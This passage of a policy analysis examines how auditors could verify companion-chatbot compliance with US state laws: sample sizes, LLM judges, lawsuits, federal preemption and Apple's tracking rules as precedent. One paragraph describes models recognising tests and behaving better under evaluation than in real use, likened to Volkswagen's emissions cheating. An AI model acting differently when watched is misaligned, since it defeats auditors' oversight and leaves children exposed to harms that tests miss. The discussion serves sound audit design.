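If an auditor finds no failures in *n* conversations, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 conversations without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.01 per cent takes about 30,000.

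A test that allows no failures is also hard on careful operators.

| True failure rate | Chance of 3,000 clean conversations |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 74% |
| 0.05% | 22% |
| 0.1% (the limit) | 5% |
| 0.2% | 0.2% |

An operator with a failure rate of 0.05 per cent, half the limit, would fail this test 78 per cent of the time. If a failed test led to a penalty, *q*₀, the chance that a compliant operator is wrongly penalized, would be very high. A larger test can allow some failures. With 30,000 conversations and an allowance of 20 failures, the same operator would pass about 92 per cent of the time, while one exactly at the limit would pass only about 4 per cent. The auditor has to fix the number of conversations and the allowance in advance, or an operator could keep adding conversations until it passed.

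The formula assumes that the conversations are independent. If an auditor runs 30 scripts 100 times each, the 3,000 conversations are not independent, because a chatbot that handles a script well once will tend to handle it well again. If the correlation between runs of the same script is 0.1, a standard correction makes them equivalent to about 275 independent conversations. A clean result would then support a limit of roughly 1.1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. Auditors can therefore improve the limit far more by adding new scripts than by repeating old ones.

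Someone also has to judge the replies. Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, estimated that labelling 26,910 replies by hand would take almost 31 weeks of full-time work. At that pace, labelling 3,000 conversations with 20 replies each would take well over a year, so a large audit needs a language model as judge. If the judge misses a fifth of the failures, the auditor needs 3,750 clean conversations instead of 3,000. If it wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of clean conversations, it will produce about 15 false alarms in 3,000, compared with the three real failures expected from a chatbot at the limit. People can easily re-check the flagged conversations, but that won't reveal the failures the judge missed.

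Deep investigations can be expensive. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, posted by Senator Jerry McNerney's office, reports that the evaluation group METR used about $400,000 worth of model access to investigate a security incident involving OpenAI's models and the company Hugging Face. OpenAI provided the access free, and the investigators used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. A companion-chatbot audit should cost much less, but its auditor could face the same awkward choice between paying for access and accepting it free from the company being audited.

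### Why a clean result may not last

A test result applies to the version tested. Escher and colleagues note that companies retire some closed models after only a few months, so a chatbot could run on several models between two audits. Adam's Law requires a new risk assessment for each substantial modification, but whether an extra audit follows depends on what the operator's own assessment finds. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good before it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update, so a similar update might reach children without an extra audit under Adam's Law. A regulator could instead tie each certificate to a named version and require the operator to repeat a fixed set of tests whenever the model or its instructions change.

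Personalisation also makes chatbots harder to audit. When Escher and colleagues told chatbots where the user lived, 21 of 23 models became more likely to give legal advice, by a median of 4.4 percentage points across all the models. One added fact changed the results, and a companion app may know hundreds of facts about a user. Because memory is off by default under Adam's Law, a new test account should resemble a typical child's account more closely than it otherwise would. For older teenagers, and for children whose parents have turned memory on, auditors would need logs or accounts with weeks of history.

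Behaviour can also change within a single conversation. In the same study, 22 of the 23 models recommended a lawyer or legal-aid organisation less often in their second reply than in their first, with a median fall of 12.6 percentage points. An auditor who tested only first replies would have overestimated how often users got a referral. For a companion chatbot, it may make sense to treat a month of conversation as one sample, which would make 3,000 independent samples much harder to collect.

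Some models can distinguish tests from real use. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked leading models to classify transcripts as one or the other. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people. A model that recognises tests may behave better in them than in real use, even if nobody instructed it to. An operator could also cheat on purpose, as Volkswagen did when it programmed diesel cars to reduce emissions during official tests.

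Suppose a chatbot fails in 1 per cent of ordinary conversations but never fails when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90 per cent of tests. The auditor would measure a failure rate of about 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the true rate, and a larger sample would only make the wrong figure more precise. Auditors can reduce the problem by using ordinary consumer accounts, giving no notice and basing their scripts on real conversations. The best check is to compare the test results with a sample of logs. If the chatbot pleads with real children far more often than with test accounts, the auditor should not rely on the test.

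### Turning a statute into test cases

To test a chatbot against a law, an auditor has to turn the law's wording into test conversations and rules for scoring them. Escher and colleagues did this for the ban on practising law without a licence. In most American states, non-lawyers may give general legal information but may not apply the law to someone's specific situation.

The researchers collected 65 rulings from 33 state and federal courts. For each ruling, they wrote a first-person account of the client's problem, followed by three requests for the kind of help the court had reserved for lawyers. The marking guide for each request followed the judge's reasoning. For example, if the judge had ruled that drafting a court filing for someone else was legal practice, a reply that suggested wording for the filing counted as a violation. The researchers ran every case on 23 models, three times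 with the user's location and three times without. By the courts' standards, 58.4 per cent of the replies contained legal advice.

Repeated tests of this kind can also detect changes in a company's policy. Anthropic removed legal advice from its list of hazards in January 2026. Claude Fable 5, released that June, gave legal advice 35.6 percentage points more often than the older Claude Haiku 4.5, although the two models also differ in other ways.

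The sample was large, but the language model that labelled it agreed with two researchers less than they agreed with each other. The researchers labelled 102 replies separately and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, while the model reached only 0.62 and 0.59 with them. Four attorneys who read some of the transcripts also found faults that the marking guide did not cover, such as failing to ask the client for essential facts. Similarly, a test built from past violations can miss new kinds of harm.

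*Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) uses a simpler format that turns each legal rule into a yes-or-no question about a reply. One of its questions for New York City's public chatbot is whether a reply states or implies that an employer may keep part of a worker's tips. For Washington's goodbye rule, an auditor could ask whether a reply states or implies that the chatbot will be lonely or hurt if the user leaves. This test would allow "Talk to you soon" but not "I'll be so lonely without you."

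Escher and colleagues could rely on judges for the difficult boundaries, but no court has yet ruled on when a chatbot's praise is disproportionate to the context. An auditor who writes the marking guide therefore partly decides what the law means. One auditor might pass a chatbot that another would fail, and operators would have an incentive to hire the more lenient one.

A shared marking guide would prevent much of this. A regulator could publish the guide with a few example conversations and keep the rest secret, so that developers could not train their models on them. In tests, some chatbots recognised Escher's court cases from the facts alone, so the researchers changed names, dates and sums of money.

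California may have a forum for writing such a guide. Senate Bill 813, which Newsom signed on the same day as AB 1405, requires a state agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", or expert AI auditors. Under the bill, working groups on standards must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Competitors could propose a maximum failure rate there with less antitrust risk than if they agreed on one privately.

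But the scheme is voluntary, and an audit that follows a standard identified under it is relevant but not conclusive in court. An earlier version, described in a California State Assembly analysis, would have created a commission to publish minimum compliance standards for AI audits. Nobody has yet written a defined set of expectations for companion chatbots, though Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told CIO Dive that safety audits work best with one.

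### Which duties can be checked

The table grades the main duties by the evidence needed to establish compliance. A duty is directly checkable if a few tests can show whether a developer complies, and statistically checkable if an auditor has to estimate a failure rate from many tests. Competitors can run both kinds of check with ordinary accounts, so they can be most confident about one another's compliance with these duties. The remaining duties require logs, internal documents or training records, which competitors will rarely see.

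| Duty | Grade | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI notices and break reminders at set intervals | Directly checkable | Timed sessions on adult and child accounts |
| Session limits, daily limits and no push notifications | Directly checkable | A child's account with no linked parent |
| Published crisis protocol, safety policy and audit summary | Directly checkable | The operator's website |
| Use of a phone's age signal | Directly checkable | Test phones set to different ages |
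| No memory of earlier sessions | Directly checkable if the chatbot repeats a detail; otherwise only with internal evidence | Invented details, then storage and settings records |
| No claims to be human | Statistically checkable | Many differently worded questions, early and late in conversations |
| Referral after a user expresses suicidal thoughts | Statistically checkable | Simulated users at several levels of risk |
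| No simulated distress at a goodbye, and no romance with minors | Statistically checkable | Many conversations and a shared marking guide |
| No disproportionate praise | Statistically checkable, with more disputes over marking | Work of varying quality, to see whether the praise varies too |
| Accuracy of age estimates from faces | Statistically checkable | Volunteers with documented birth dates |
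| Accuracy of age estimates from behaviour | Only with internal evidence | Account histories of users whose ages are known |
| Detection of real users at risk of suicide | Only with internal evidence | Samples of flagged and unflagged conversations |
| Escalation once the operator "determines" that a threat is imminent | Only with internal evidence | Detection records matched with the response |
| No praise or other output "designed to" prolong use | Only with internal evidence | Model instructions, training rewards and managers' messages |
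| No sale of children's data and no targeted advertising based on their chats | Only with internal evidence | Contracts, data transfers and advertising systems |
| Risk assessment and mitigation before release | Only with internal evidence | Dated assessments, test results and release decisions |

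## How developers have responded across differing state laws

The largest developers have announced their main changes publicly, so competitors can see how one another behave without waiting for the first audits. Many of these changes came before the state laws took effect, and several went further than any law required. If the laws were coordinating developers, the changes should have followed them in both timing and content.

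### What changed and when

| Date | Change | Events shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Replika removes erotic role-play | Italy's data-protection authority orders it to stop processing Italian users' data |
| October 2024 | Character.AI adds crisis-line pop-ups and a notice after an hour of use | Megan Garcia sues the same week |
| July 2025 | Google announces age estimation for American accounts | Britain's online age-check duties take effect |
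| 4 August 2025 | OpenAI adds break reminders to ChatGPT | SB 243 is pending in California |
| 29 August 2025 | Meta says it will train its chatbots to avoid romance and self-harm with teenagers | Reuters reports that Meta's internal rules allowed "sensual" chats with children |
| 29 September 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls | The Raine family sues; California's legislature passes SB 243 |
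| 29 October 2025 | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November | Newsom signs SB 243; two senators introduce a federal ban on AI companions for minors |
| 20 January 2026 | OpenAI begins rolling out age prediction | SB 243 takes effect, but OpenAI had announced the plan in September |
| 23 January 2026 | Meta says it will pause teenagers' access to its AI characters | SB 243 takes effect; a child-safety trial against Meta in New Mexico is about to start |
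| August 2026 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens | Florida sues OpenAI; Adam's Law is moving through the legislature |

Character.AI ended open-ended chat for all its teenage users in every state, although no American companion-chatbot law then in force required a company to exclude minors, offer parental controls or predict users' ages. SB 243 would have let the company keep those users if it followed the law's rules for minors. The company said that under-18s made up less than 10 per cent of its users.

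Character.AI gave up users while its rivals kept theirs, which a developer in the prisoner's dilemma would not do, and Meta took a similar step three months later. The most likely explanation is that lawsuits and bad press had already changed what the two companies stood to lose. In the payoff model, a lawsuit works like the penalty *t* applied to a single developer, whereas a statute applies it to every covered competitor, so companies that had not been sued had much less reason to follow.

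The changes did not all point towards restraint, either. OpenAI's announcement about erotica came the day after Newsom signed SB 243.

SB 243 has required operators to publish their crisis protocols online since 1 January 2026. A published protocol would be better evidence that the statute had worked than an improved crisis response, because a lawsuit also gives a company reasons to improve its response but no particular reason to publish a protocol by that date. Archived copies of operators' websites from December 2025 and January 2026 would show which operators met the deadline, including small apps whose changes aren't covered in the news.

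### Why the dates cannot identify the cause

Character.AI announced its ban 16 days after Newsom signed SB 243, one day after the federal bill appeared, and about six weeks after several more families sued. Any of the three could have prompted the ban, and the timing doesn't show which did.

The same few deaths led to the lawsuits and the statutes, so the two would have arrived close together even if only one affected companies. Lawsuits can also lead to statutes. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, argued that Florida's case against OpenAI gives other plaintiffs a model to follow and shows lawmakers which problems they might want to prohibit.

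Companies also respond to laws and enforcement they expect. OpenAI launched parental controls two weeks before Newsom signed SB 243, after the legislature had passed it. In December 2025, weeks before the law took effect, 42 attorneys general wrote to major AI companies demanding stronger safeguards and more testing (ConsumerAffairs, *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*). A company that tightened its safeguards that winter could have been preparing for the statute, the attorneys general or both. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) found that some companies had begun changing their practices to prepare for possible investigations. This favours the liability explanation, at least for those companies.

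A much better test will be possible from 1 January 2027, when Washington begins requiring an hourly reminder for minors. Texas has no such law. A researcher could run identical teenage accounts in both states during December and January. If the reminders appear only in Washington, and only in January, the statute almost certainly caused them, since publicity and the risk of a national scandal are the same in both states. If they appear in both states on 1 January, the operator has probably adopted Washington's rule nationally. The test would not work for Character.AI if it has kept the hourly notice it introduced in 2024.

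### Where barred teenagers went

Whether Character.AI's ban protected teenagers depends partly on what they did next. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 American teenagers in September and October 2025, just before the ban. Nine per cent said they used Character.AI, and 59 per cent said they used ChatGPT. Repeating the survey would show whether Character.AI's share fell, but researchers would have to follow the same teenagers over time to learn what, if anything, each one used instead. Download rankings are a poor substitute because they don't show users' ages.

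The farewell study described earlier can be used to estimate roughly how many teenagers barred from Character.AI could move to another app before the benefit disappeared. Character.AI gave manipulative replies to 26.5 per cent of goodbyes, and PolyBuzz to 59 per cent. Suppose some of the barred teenagers move to PolyBuzz and say goodbye as often as before, while the rest stop using companion apps. The total number of manipulative replies they receive falls only if fewer than about 45 per cent of them move (26.5 ÷ 59). The result could be quite different if they move to ChatGPT instead, and manipulative goodbyes are only one of the harms that matter.

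Evidence from another industry suggests that movement of this size is possible. In 2025 David Lang and colleagues studied internet searches in American states that had required pornography sites to check ages. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51 per cent, while searches for the largest one that did not rose by 48 per cent. The study tracked searches rather than visits, and it covered adults as well as minors. Someone attached to a particular character may also be less willing to switch than someone looking for a video. Still, the result suggests that a rule obeyed only by the best-known companies may send users to companies that ignore it.

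Evidence about the smaller apps is mostly anecdotal. In April 2025 Common Sense Media, working with Stanford researchers, reported that teenagers could easily get around the age limits on companion apps such as Nomi and Replika. None of the state laws had taken effect by then, so the finding is only a baseline for judging compliance. To measure compliance, researchers could open adult and teenage accounts on the 50 most-downloaded companion apps from a New York address and count how many apps show the notices and crisis referrals that Article 47 requires. This survey would be cheap compared with an audit, and large developers could learn from it how many of their small rivals are ignoring the law.

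### When one state's rule becomes national

An operator facing different state rules can follow the strictest one everywhere or build a separate version of its chatbot for the state with that rule. The choice depends on how much profit per user the operator loses under the rule and how much a separate version costs to build and maintain.

Suppose an operator has 1,000,000 American users, of whom 100,000 are minors. About 2,000 of the minors live in Washington and 12,000 in California, roughly in line with the states' populations. A separate version for one state costs $200,000 a year. The hourly reminder reduces profit by 10 cents per user, and California's default limits cost $20 per child. The dollar figures are illustrative.

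| | Washington's hourly reminder | California's default limits |
|---|---|---|
| Minors outside the state | 98,000 | 88,000 |
| Profit lost by applying the rule to them | $9,800 | $1,760,000 |
| Cost of a separate state version | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Cheaper choice | One national version | A separate version for California |

The operator could show the reminder to every adult and still save money, even though this would raise the cost of a national version to about $100,000. California's default limits are different because they directly reduce the time users spend in the app.

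The cheaper option depends on the operator's size. An operator with a tenth as many users would lose only $176,000 by applying California's limits to minors in the other states, so a national version would be slightly cheaper than a separate one for California. It might instead decide that serving 1,200 Californian children is not worth the effort and block them, provided it can identify them cheaply. Small companies could therefore apply California's rule nationwide while the largest ones apply it only in California.

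The legal scholar Anu Bradford, who studied why companies apply European rules worldwide, named non-divisibility as one condition, meaning that a company cannot easily make two versions of its product. Operators can easily set session limits and push notifications for each account, but a model's trained behavior is harder to vary by state. If an operator trains its chatbot not to plead with users who say goodbye, the change will tend to carry over to users in Texas, although separate instructions for each state could partly undo it. Operators are therefore more likely to follow a state's rules nationwide when those rules cover what a chatbot says than when they cover its settings.

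Following the strictest rule also works only if the rules can be ranked. A national product that followed New York's memory limit, for example, could be worse at noticing that an Oregon teenager's crisis was growing. Gluck and Fryc describe compliance as increasingly fragmented. Fragmentation gives operators a reason to prefer one national version but can also leave them unsure what that version should contain.

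### Who has sued, and under which laws

State attorneys general have sued chatbot companies repeatedly in 2026, mostly under consumer-protection laws that long predate chatbots.

| Action | Date | Target | Main legal basis | Companion-chatbot law in force there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | January 2026 | Character Technologies | Consumer protection and privacy | No |
| Florida | 1 June 2026 | OpenAI and Sam Altman | Deceptive and unfair practices, negligence, strict liability and other claims | No |
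| Investigation led by New York and California | June 2026 | OpenAI | No suit yet | Yes, in both |
| Eight states | 14 October 2026 | OpenAI | Unfair and deceptive practices | No |
| Oregon | 17 November 2026 | OpenAI | Alleged danger to children and misleading of parents | No, from 1 January 2027 |
| Nadeze Connelly, a Bay Area mother | Reported 4 December 2026 | Google and the developer of PolyBuzz | "California's new chatbot law" | Yes |

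Florida's complaint has ten counts and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General alleges that minors have become addicted to a tool that feigns compassion to collect their data. The state asked for a temporary injunction in September (Perry, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, 2026).

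The eight states that sued OpenAI in October were Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately but used the same counsel and large identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were not. They also cite the chatbot's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to make users dependent. Montana also brought claims under state privacy law.

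Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have passed companion-chatbot laws that do not take effect until 2027, and the other five states have none. The October suits concern much of the same conduct as the new laws, but they therefore cannot show how well those laws work. Oregon also sued six weeks before its chatbot law could apply. Its suit seeks $2.035 billion, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026).

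New York's attorney general has been able to enforce Article 47 since November 2025. Her office and California's are leading the multistate investigation of OpenAI, and ConsumerAffairs reported that New York subpoenaed documents on user engagement and retention and on activities involving minors. These records could show why OpenAI designed its chatbot as it did, and outsiders can't obtain them with a test account. The investigation could lead to a claim under Article 47 or general consumer law, or it could end without one.

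SB 243 ordinarily does not apply to conversations before 2026, so it does not cover the deaths of Sewell Setzer III and Adam Raine. Connelly's case may be one of the first private claims under the law. Focal News' *Bay Area Mother Sues Google and PolyBuzz Developer* (2026) reports that she accuses the companies of letting her nine-year-old daughter access sexually explicit role-play without age verification. The article does not name the statute, but it is probably SB 243, because the main duties of Adam's Law have not taken effect.

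That case could test SB 243's actual-knowledge requirement, since a developer that never asked the girl's age may argue that it didn't know she was a minor. Connelly could try to use what her daughter wrote to show that it did know. Google may have a different defence if it only distributed the app, because a court would then have to decide whether an app store counts as an operator.

### Why suits against one company coordinate poorly

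A consumer-protection suit can force a company to change, but it applies to one company at a time. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company wants policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company" (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). This is convenient for a defendant to say, but it is also the argument for coordinating competing developers through common rules.

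Attorneys general have good reason to begin with OpenAI. According to the lawsuits, ChatGPT has nearly half of the American market, so even a low rate of harm could affect many people. But specialist companion apps did much worse than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the suicide-risk tests described earlier. GPT-5.5's results are no defence to the suits, which also concern older models. The tests suggest, though, that some of the most harmful products belong to companies that face a much smaller threat of litigation than OpenAI, the largest company.

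Deception claims also depend on what a company has said. If a developer advertises its chatbot as safe for teenagers, prosecutors can try to disprove that claim. It is harder to accuse the developer of an obscure app of lying if it has promised nothing, though prosecutors can still argue that the app's design is unfair. A company worried mainly about deception claims can therefore reduce its risk by toning down its advertising without changing the chatbot. A ban on simulated distress, by contrast, applies regardless of what the company has promised.

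Political support for these suits seems fairly broad. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) pointed out that seven of the eight attorneys general who sued in October were Republicans. Oregon's Dan Rayfield is a Democrat. In November, Democrats won the attorney general's office in two of the eight states, Iowa and Kansas, so new officials will inherit those cases. IAPP sees the suits as a sign that attorneys general are willing to act quickly against AI developers.

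### Federal preemption

Congress could still preempt, or override, state companion-chatbot laws. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and his advisers to draft federal legislation to override them. The order cannot itself repeal state laws, and Trump told the drafters to leave child-safety laws alone. Six months later states were regulating AI more than before, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

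Congress then considered several versions of preemption. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would block laws related to AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). A reminder in a finished product has little to do with development, but a mandatory risk assessment before release might. The draft could therefore block part of Adam's Law but leave Washington's hourly notice in place. If preemption began in mid-2027, it would still be in force at the January 2029 deadline for California's first audits.

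That same month, the White House offered to support federal bills on children's online safety, unauthorised digital replicas and age verification if Congress blocked state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*). Such a deal might remove state rules on chatbot manipulation without replacing them with federal ones. A draft Senate bill in September combined preemption with a federal duty of care for AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

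The November elections made it harder for Congress to broadly override state laws. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so they can block a bill that simply removes state protections. Londono (2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*) points out that new AI legislation must also survive a veto by a president who wants light regulation. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. With 259 and 56 seats, Democrats would need the votes of at least 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Any federal law will probably have to be a compromise, and the state laws remain in force until one passes.

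The content of a federal law matters more for coordination than whether it preempts state law. A single national rule against manipulating minors would give every developer the same text and end disputes over which state's wording to follow. A federal minimum that let states go further would keep some differences but raise the standard in states with no law. A federal law that overrode state laws without including any rule on manipulation would be the worst for coordination, because every operator would know that its rivals had been freed from the state rules at the same time.

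### First Amendment challenges

Courts do not appear to have ruled yet on a free-speech challenge to a companion-chatbot law. In the closest pending case, the trade group NetChoice (2026) sued New York on 13 November 2026 over a law requiring social media platforms to display mental-health warnings written by the state. According to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*, the group argues that the law unconstitutionally compels companies to convey the state's message, and that a court has already blocked a similar law in Colorado.

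The notice that a chatbot is AI should be easier to defend because it is plainly factual. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government may require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about their services if the requirement is reasonable and not unduly burdensome. According to the text on LegiScan, SB 243 also requires operators to state that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. That statement is closer to a warning label because it expresses a judgement that an operator might dispute.

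Bans on what a chatbot may say raise the question of whether its output is protected speech. In May 2025 the federal judge in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI said she was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, but she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive speech. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the question.

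If chatbot output is protected speech, New York's law is probably the most vulnerable to challenge because it bans personal opinions, and courts are usually suspicious of laws that single out speech for its content. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's restriction on selling violent video games to minors and refused to create a new category of unprotected speech for children. New York could answer that its law regulates a product's design, not a message, and that a chatbot that responds to a lonely child differs from a packaged game. Washington's ban on simulated distress at a goodbye is narrower and targets a more specific harm, so a judge might uphold it while rejecting New York's ban on opinions.

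Even a partial industry victory in court could disrupt coordination. Federal courts generally limit an injunction to the parties before them, but when a trade association sues, the injunction can cover its members. NetChoice's members include Google and Meta. If the group won such an order against a chatbot law, those companies could stop complying while rivals outside the group still had to comply. The court would have created the incomplete coverage problem described in the payoff model. Other operators would presumably rush to file their own suits.

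### How expected repeal weakens a law today

A company deciding whether to comply has to guess whether it will ever pay the penalty. If a court strikes down a law as unconstitutional, prosecutors generally cannot collect penalties even for earlier violations, so a company that expects this ruling has a reason to ignore the law now. Repeal or preemption protects violators less reliably, because a state may still be able to punish earlier violations, depending on how the new law is written.

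In the original prisoner's dilemma, a penalty of 4 was enough to make both developers restrain themselves. If they believe the penalty has only a 60 per cent chance of surviving in court, its expected value falls to 2.4, and one developer restrains itself while the other exploits its users. If they put the chance below 50 per cent, both exploit their users. The same penalty makes both restrain themselves only if they put the chance above 75 per cent.

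Doubt about whether a state law will last also discourages spending that takes years to pay off. Suppose an age-assurance system costs $6 million to build and reduces expected penalties by $3 million a year. Over three years it saves $9 million, so it is worth building. If the operator sees a 60 per cent chance that Congress will override the law after the first year, the expected saving drops to $5.4 million, and it makes more sense to wait. Such doubt hardly affects cheap measures like an hourly reminder, but it is much more likely to discourage spending on California's audits, because they are expensive and the first are not due until 2029.

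Developers also have to guess what their rivals believe. A developer may think a law will survive in court but still expect a more sceptical competitor to ignore it, and could then lose users by complying. An early court decision upholding even one of these statutes would give all developers the same reason to expect enforcement.

Large developers will remain exposed to general consumer law if the chatbot statutes are invalidated. OpenAI would still have to answer the suits from Florida, Oregon and the eight other states. The developer of a small companion app that no attorney general has noticed faces much less risk from consumer law, so doubts about the chatbot statutes weaken its incentive to comply more than a large developer's.

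## Earlier coordination through app-store rules

Companion apps have to follow the rules of the stores that distribute them as well as the law. Apple sets the rules for its App Store on iPhones, and Google does the same for its Play Store on Android phones. Neither company has to go to court to remove an app that breaks its rules.

This power lets a store coordinate rival developers, because they all face the same conditions and any developer that breaks them risks losing access to its customers. The developers don't have to agree with each other on anything, so they avoid the Sherman Act problem described earlier, although the store may face antitrust claims of its own.

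### How Apple restricted tracking

Advertisers used to follow people from app to app with the Identifier for Advertisers (IDFA), a random code that the iPhone's operating system assigned to each device. In April 2021 Apple introduced App Tracking Transparency (ATT), which requires an app to ask permission before it tracks a user across other companies' apps and websites. If the user refuses, the operating system withholds the code, so a developer can't get it by ignoring the rule.

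Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues (2022), in *Goodbye Tracking?*, compared two versions of each of 1,759 apps from the British App Store, one from before the change and one updated after it. They ran each version for 30 seconds and recorded the data it sent. They also counted tracking libraries, the ready-made code that advertising and analytics companies supply to developers.

| Measure | Before ATT | After ATT |
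|---|---|---|
| Apps that sent the IDFA | 26.0% | 0% |
| Average number of tracking libraries per app | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Average number of tracking domains contacted at first start | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Apps that sent the phone's model | 60.2% | 74.5% |
| Apps that sent the operating system's version | 79.9% | 86.9% |

The older versions ran on a phone that allowed tracking and the newer ones on a phone that refused it. The zero therefore shows that refusing tracking worked in every app tested, not that advertisers stopped using the IDFA. Many users refused. PPC Land's *Apple ATT shifted 0.07% of apps to paid downloads* (2026) cites an estimate by Kraft and colleagues that the share of American users advertisers could track fell from 72.6 to 17.9 per cent.

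European law already required consent for most of this tracking, but many apps had ignored it. Kollnig and colleagues found it worrying that a few changes by one company seemed to have done more than years of effort by regulators. This is a warning for state chatbot laws, because a duty that legally bound every competitor did not make them behave alike until somebody enforced it.

Apple's technical block covered only the identifier. Its written rules also forbid fingerprinting, which means combining details such as a phone's model, language and software version to single out one device, but the operating system did not prevent it. Kollnig and colleagues found nine apps that obtained a shared identifier from the servers of Umeng, a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, and reported this to Apple in November 2021. In February 2022, they found that some apps were still fetching the Umeng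 identifier. Others had added a layer of encryption, so the researchers could no longer see what those apps were exchanging.

### What developers lost and what they did instead

ATT was expensive for companies that relied on targeted advertising. *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* found that click-through rates on the most affected Meta advertisements fell by 37 per cent. Online retailers that had depended heavily on Meta lost between 8 and 40 per cent of their revenue relative to less dependent ones, and smaller retailers bore most of the loss. App developers told Britain's competition regulator that their revenue had fallen by 25 to 30 per cent or more.

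These developers all lost the identifier at the same time and still earned less than before, so ATT did not free them from a prisoner's dilemma. It resembles the version of the payoff model in which exploitation enlarges the whole market, so developers would rather have no rule. Apple could still impose ATT because it did not need their consent.

The economist Reinhold Kesler found that ATT caused almost no shift toward charging for apps, though many people had expected one, according to PPC Land's report of his July 2026 results. He followed more than 580,000 Apple apps and compared them with apps on Google Play. ATT raised the share of apps with an upfront price by 0.071 percentage points and the share with in-app purchases by 0.104 points.

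Developers seem to have collected more data of their own instead. Among apps that survived until 2025, the share that disclosed collecting data linked to a user's identity rose from 10.4 to 24.1 per cent. Some of this increase probably occurred only because far more apps had filled in Apple's disclosure form by 2025. Comparing apps within the 2025 data largely avoids this problem, and it shows that apps launched after ATT disclosed collecting linked data more often than older apps did, especially names and email addresses.

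Companion-app developers could respond to a ban on simulated distress in the same way, by switching to the curiosity hints that De Freitas and colleagues tested.

### The competition cases against Apple

Apple wrote the App Tracking Transparency (ATT) rule and also sold advertising. The rule's definition of tracking covers data combined across different companies. Apple's advertising uses data from within its own services, so Apple did not have to show the ATT prompt for its ads.

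France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, fined Apple €150 million in March 2025 over App Tracking Transparency (ATT). According to the authority's *Targeted advertising*, ATT's aim was acceptable but its design was not. Consent given through Apple's prompt did not satisfy French data-protection law, so publishers had to show their own second prompt. Users therefore had to agree to tracking twice, though they could refuse it once. Apple asked only once for consent to its own data collection, and before iOS 15 it did not ask at all. Small publishers suffered most because they had little data of their own. Apple appealed, and according to *Apple fined €150M over App Tracking Transparency*, the Paris Court of Appeal had not ruled on the merits as of April 2026.

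The Italian Competition Authority (2025) fined Apple a further €98.6 million that December. It also objected to the double request and concluded that Apple could have protected privacy just as well by letting developers obtain consent in one step.

Germany's regulator, the Bundeskartellamt, did not fine Apple or find an infringement. Apple denied breaking the law but accepted binding commitments in August 2026 (PPC Land, *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany*, 2026). Apple must remove a warning hand symbol and the word "tracking" from the prompt, and bring its wording closer to Apple's own prompt. Developers will have up to 4,000 characters to explain why advertising pays for their apps. An independent trustee will monitor the commitments for seven years.

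Poland followed in October with an order that also removes the word "tracking" and creates a liaison officer for publishers' complaints, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *UOKiK intervenes in Apple's App Tracking Transparency policy* (2026). In Britain, Apple faces a £2 billion claim on behalf of app developers. Tsai (2026), in *UK App Tracking Transparency Lawsuit*, quotes Apple's reply that it was "bound by the exact same requirements as all developers".

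These remedies may also weaken the protection. Reuter (2026) argued in *Kartellamt verpflichtet Apple zu manipulativem Design* that the German decision, in a case that newspaper publishers helped to bring, dilutes a warning that had served users well. The regulator's president had already said that the aim was a free decision, not more consent. The regulators have the better argument on the double prompt, since asking twice for the same permission protects nobody. Reuter's objection to the wording has some support from France's data-protection authority, which had told the Autorité de la concurrence that a marginal change would fix the double prompt and keep existing protections, including the mention of tracking.

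### Labels that developers fill in themselves

Since December 2020 Apple has also required developers to state on an app's store page what data the app collects. These privacy labels do not affect what the app can do, and their accuracy depends on the developer.

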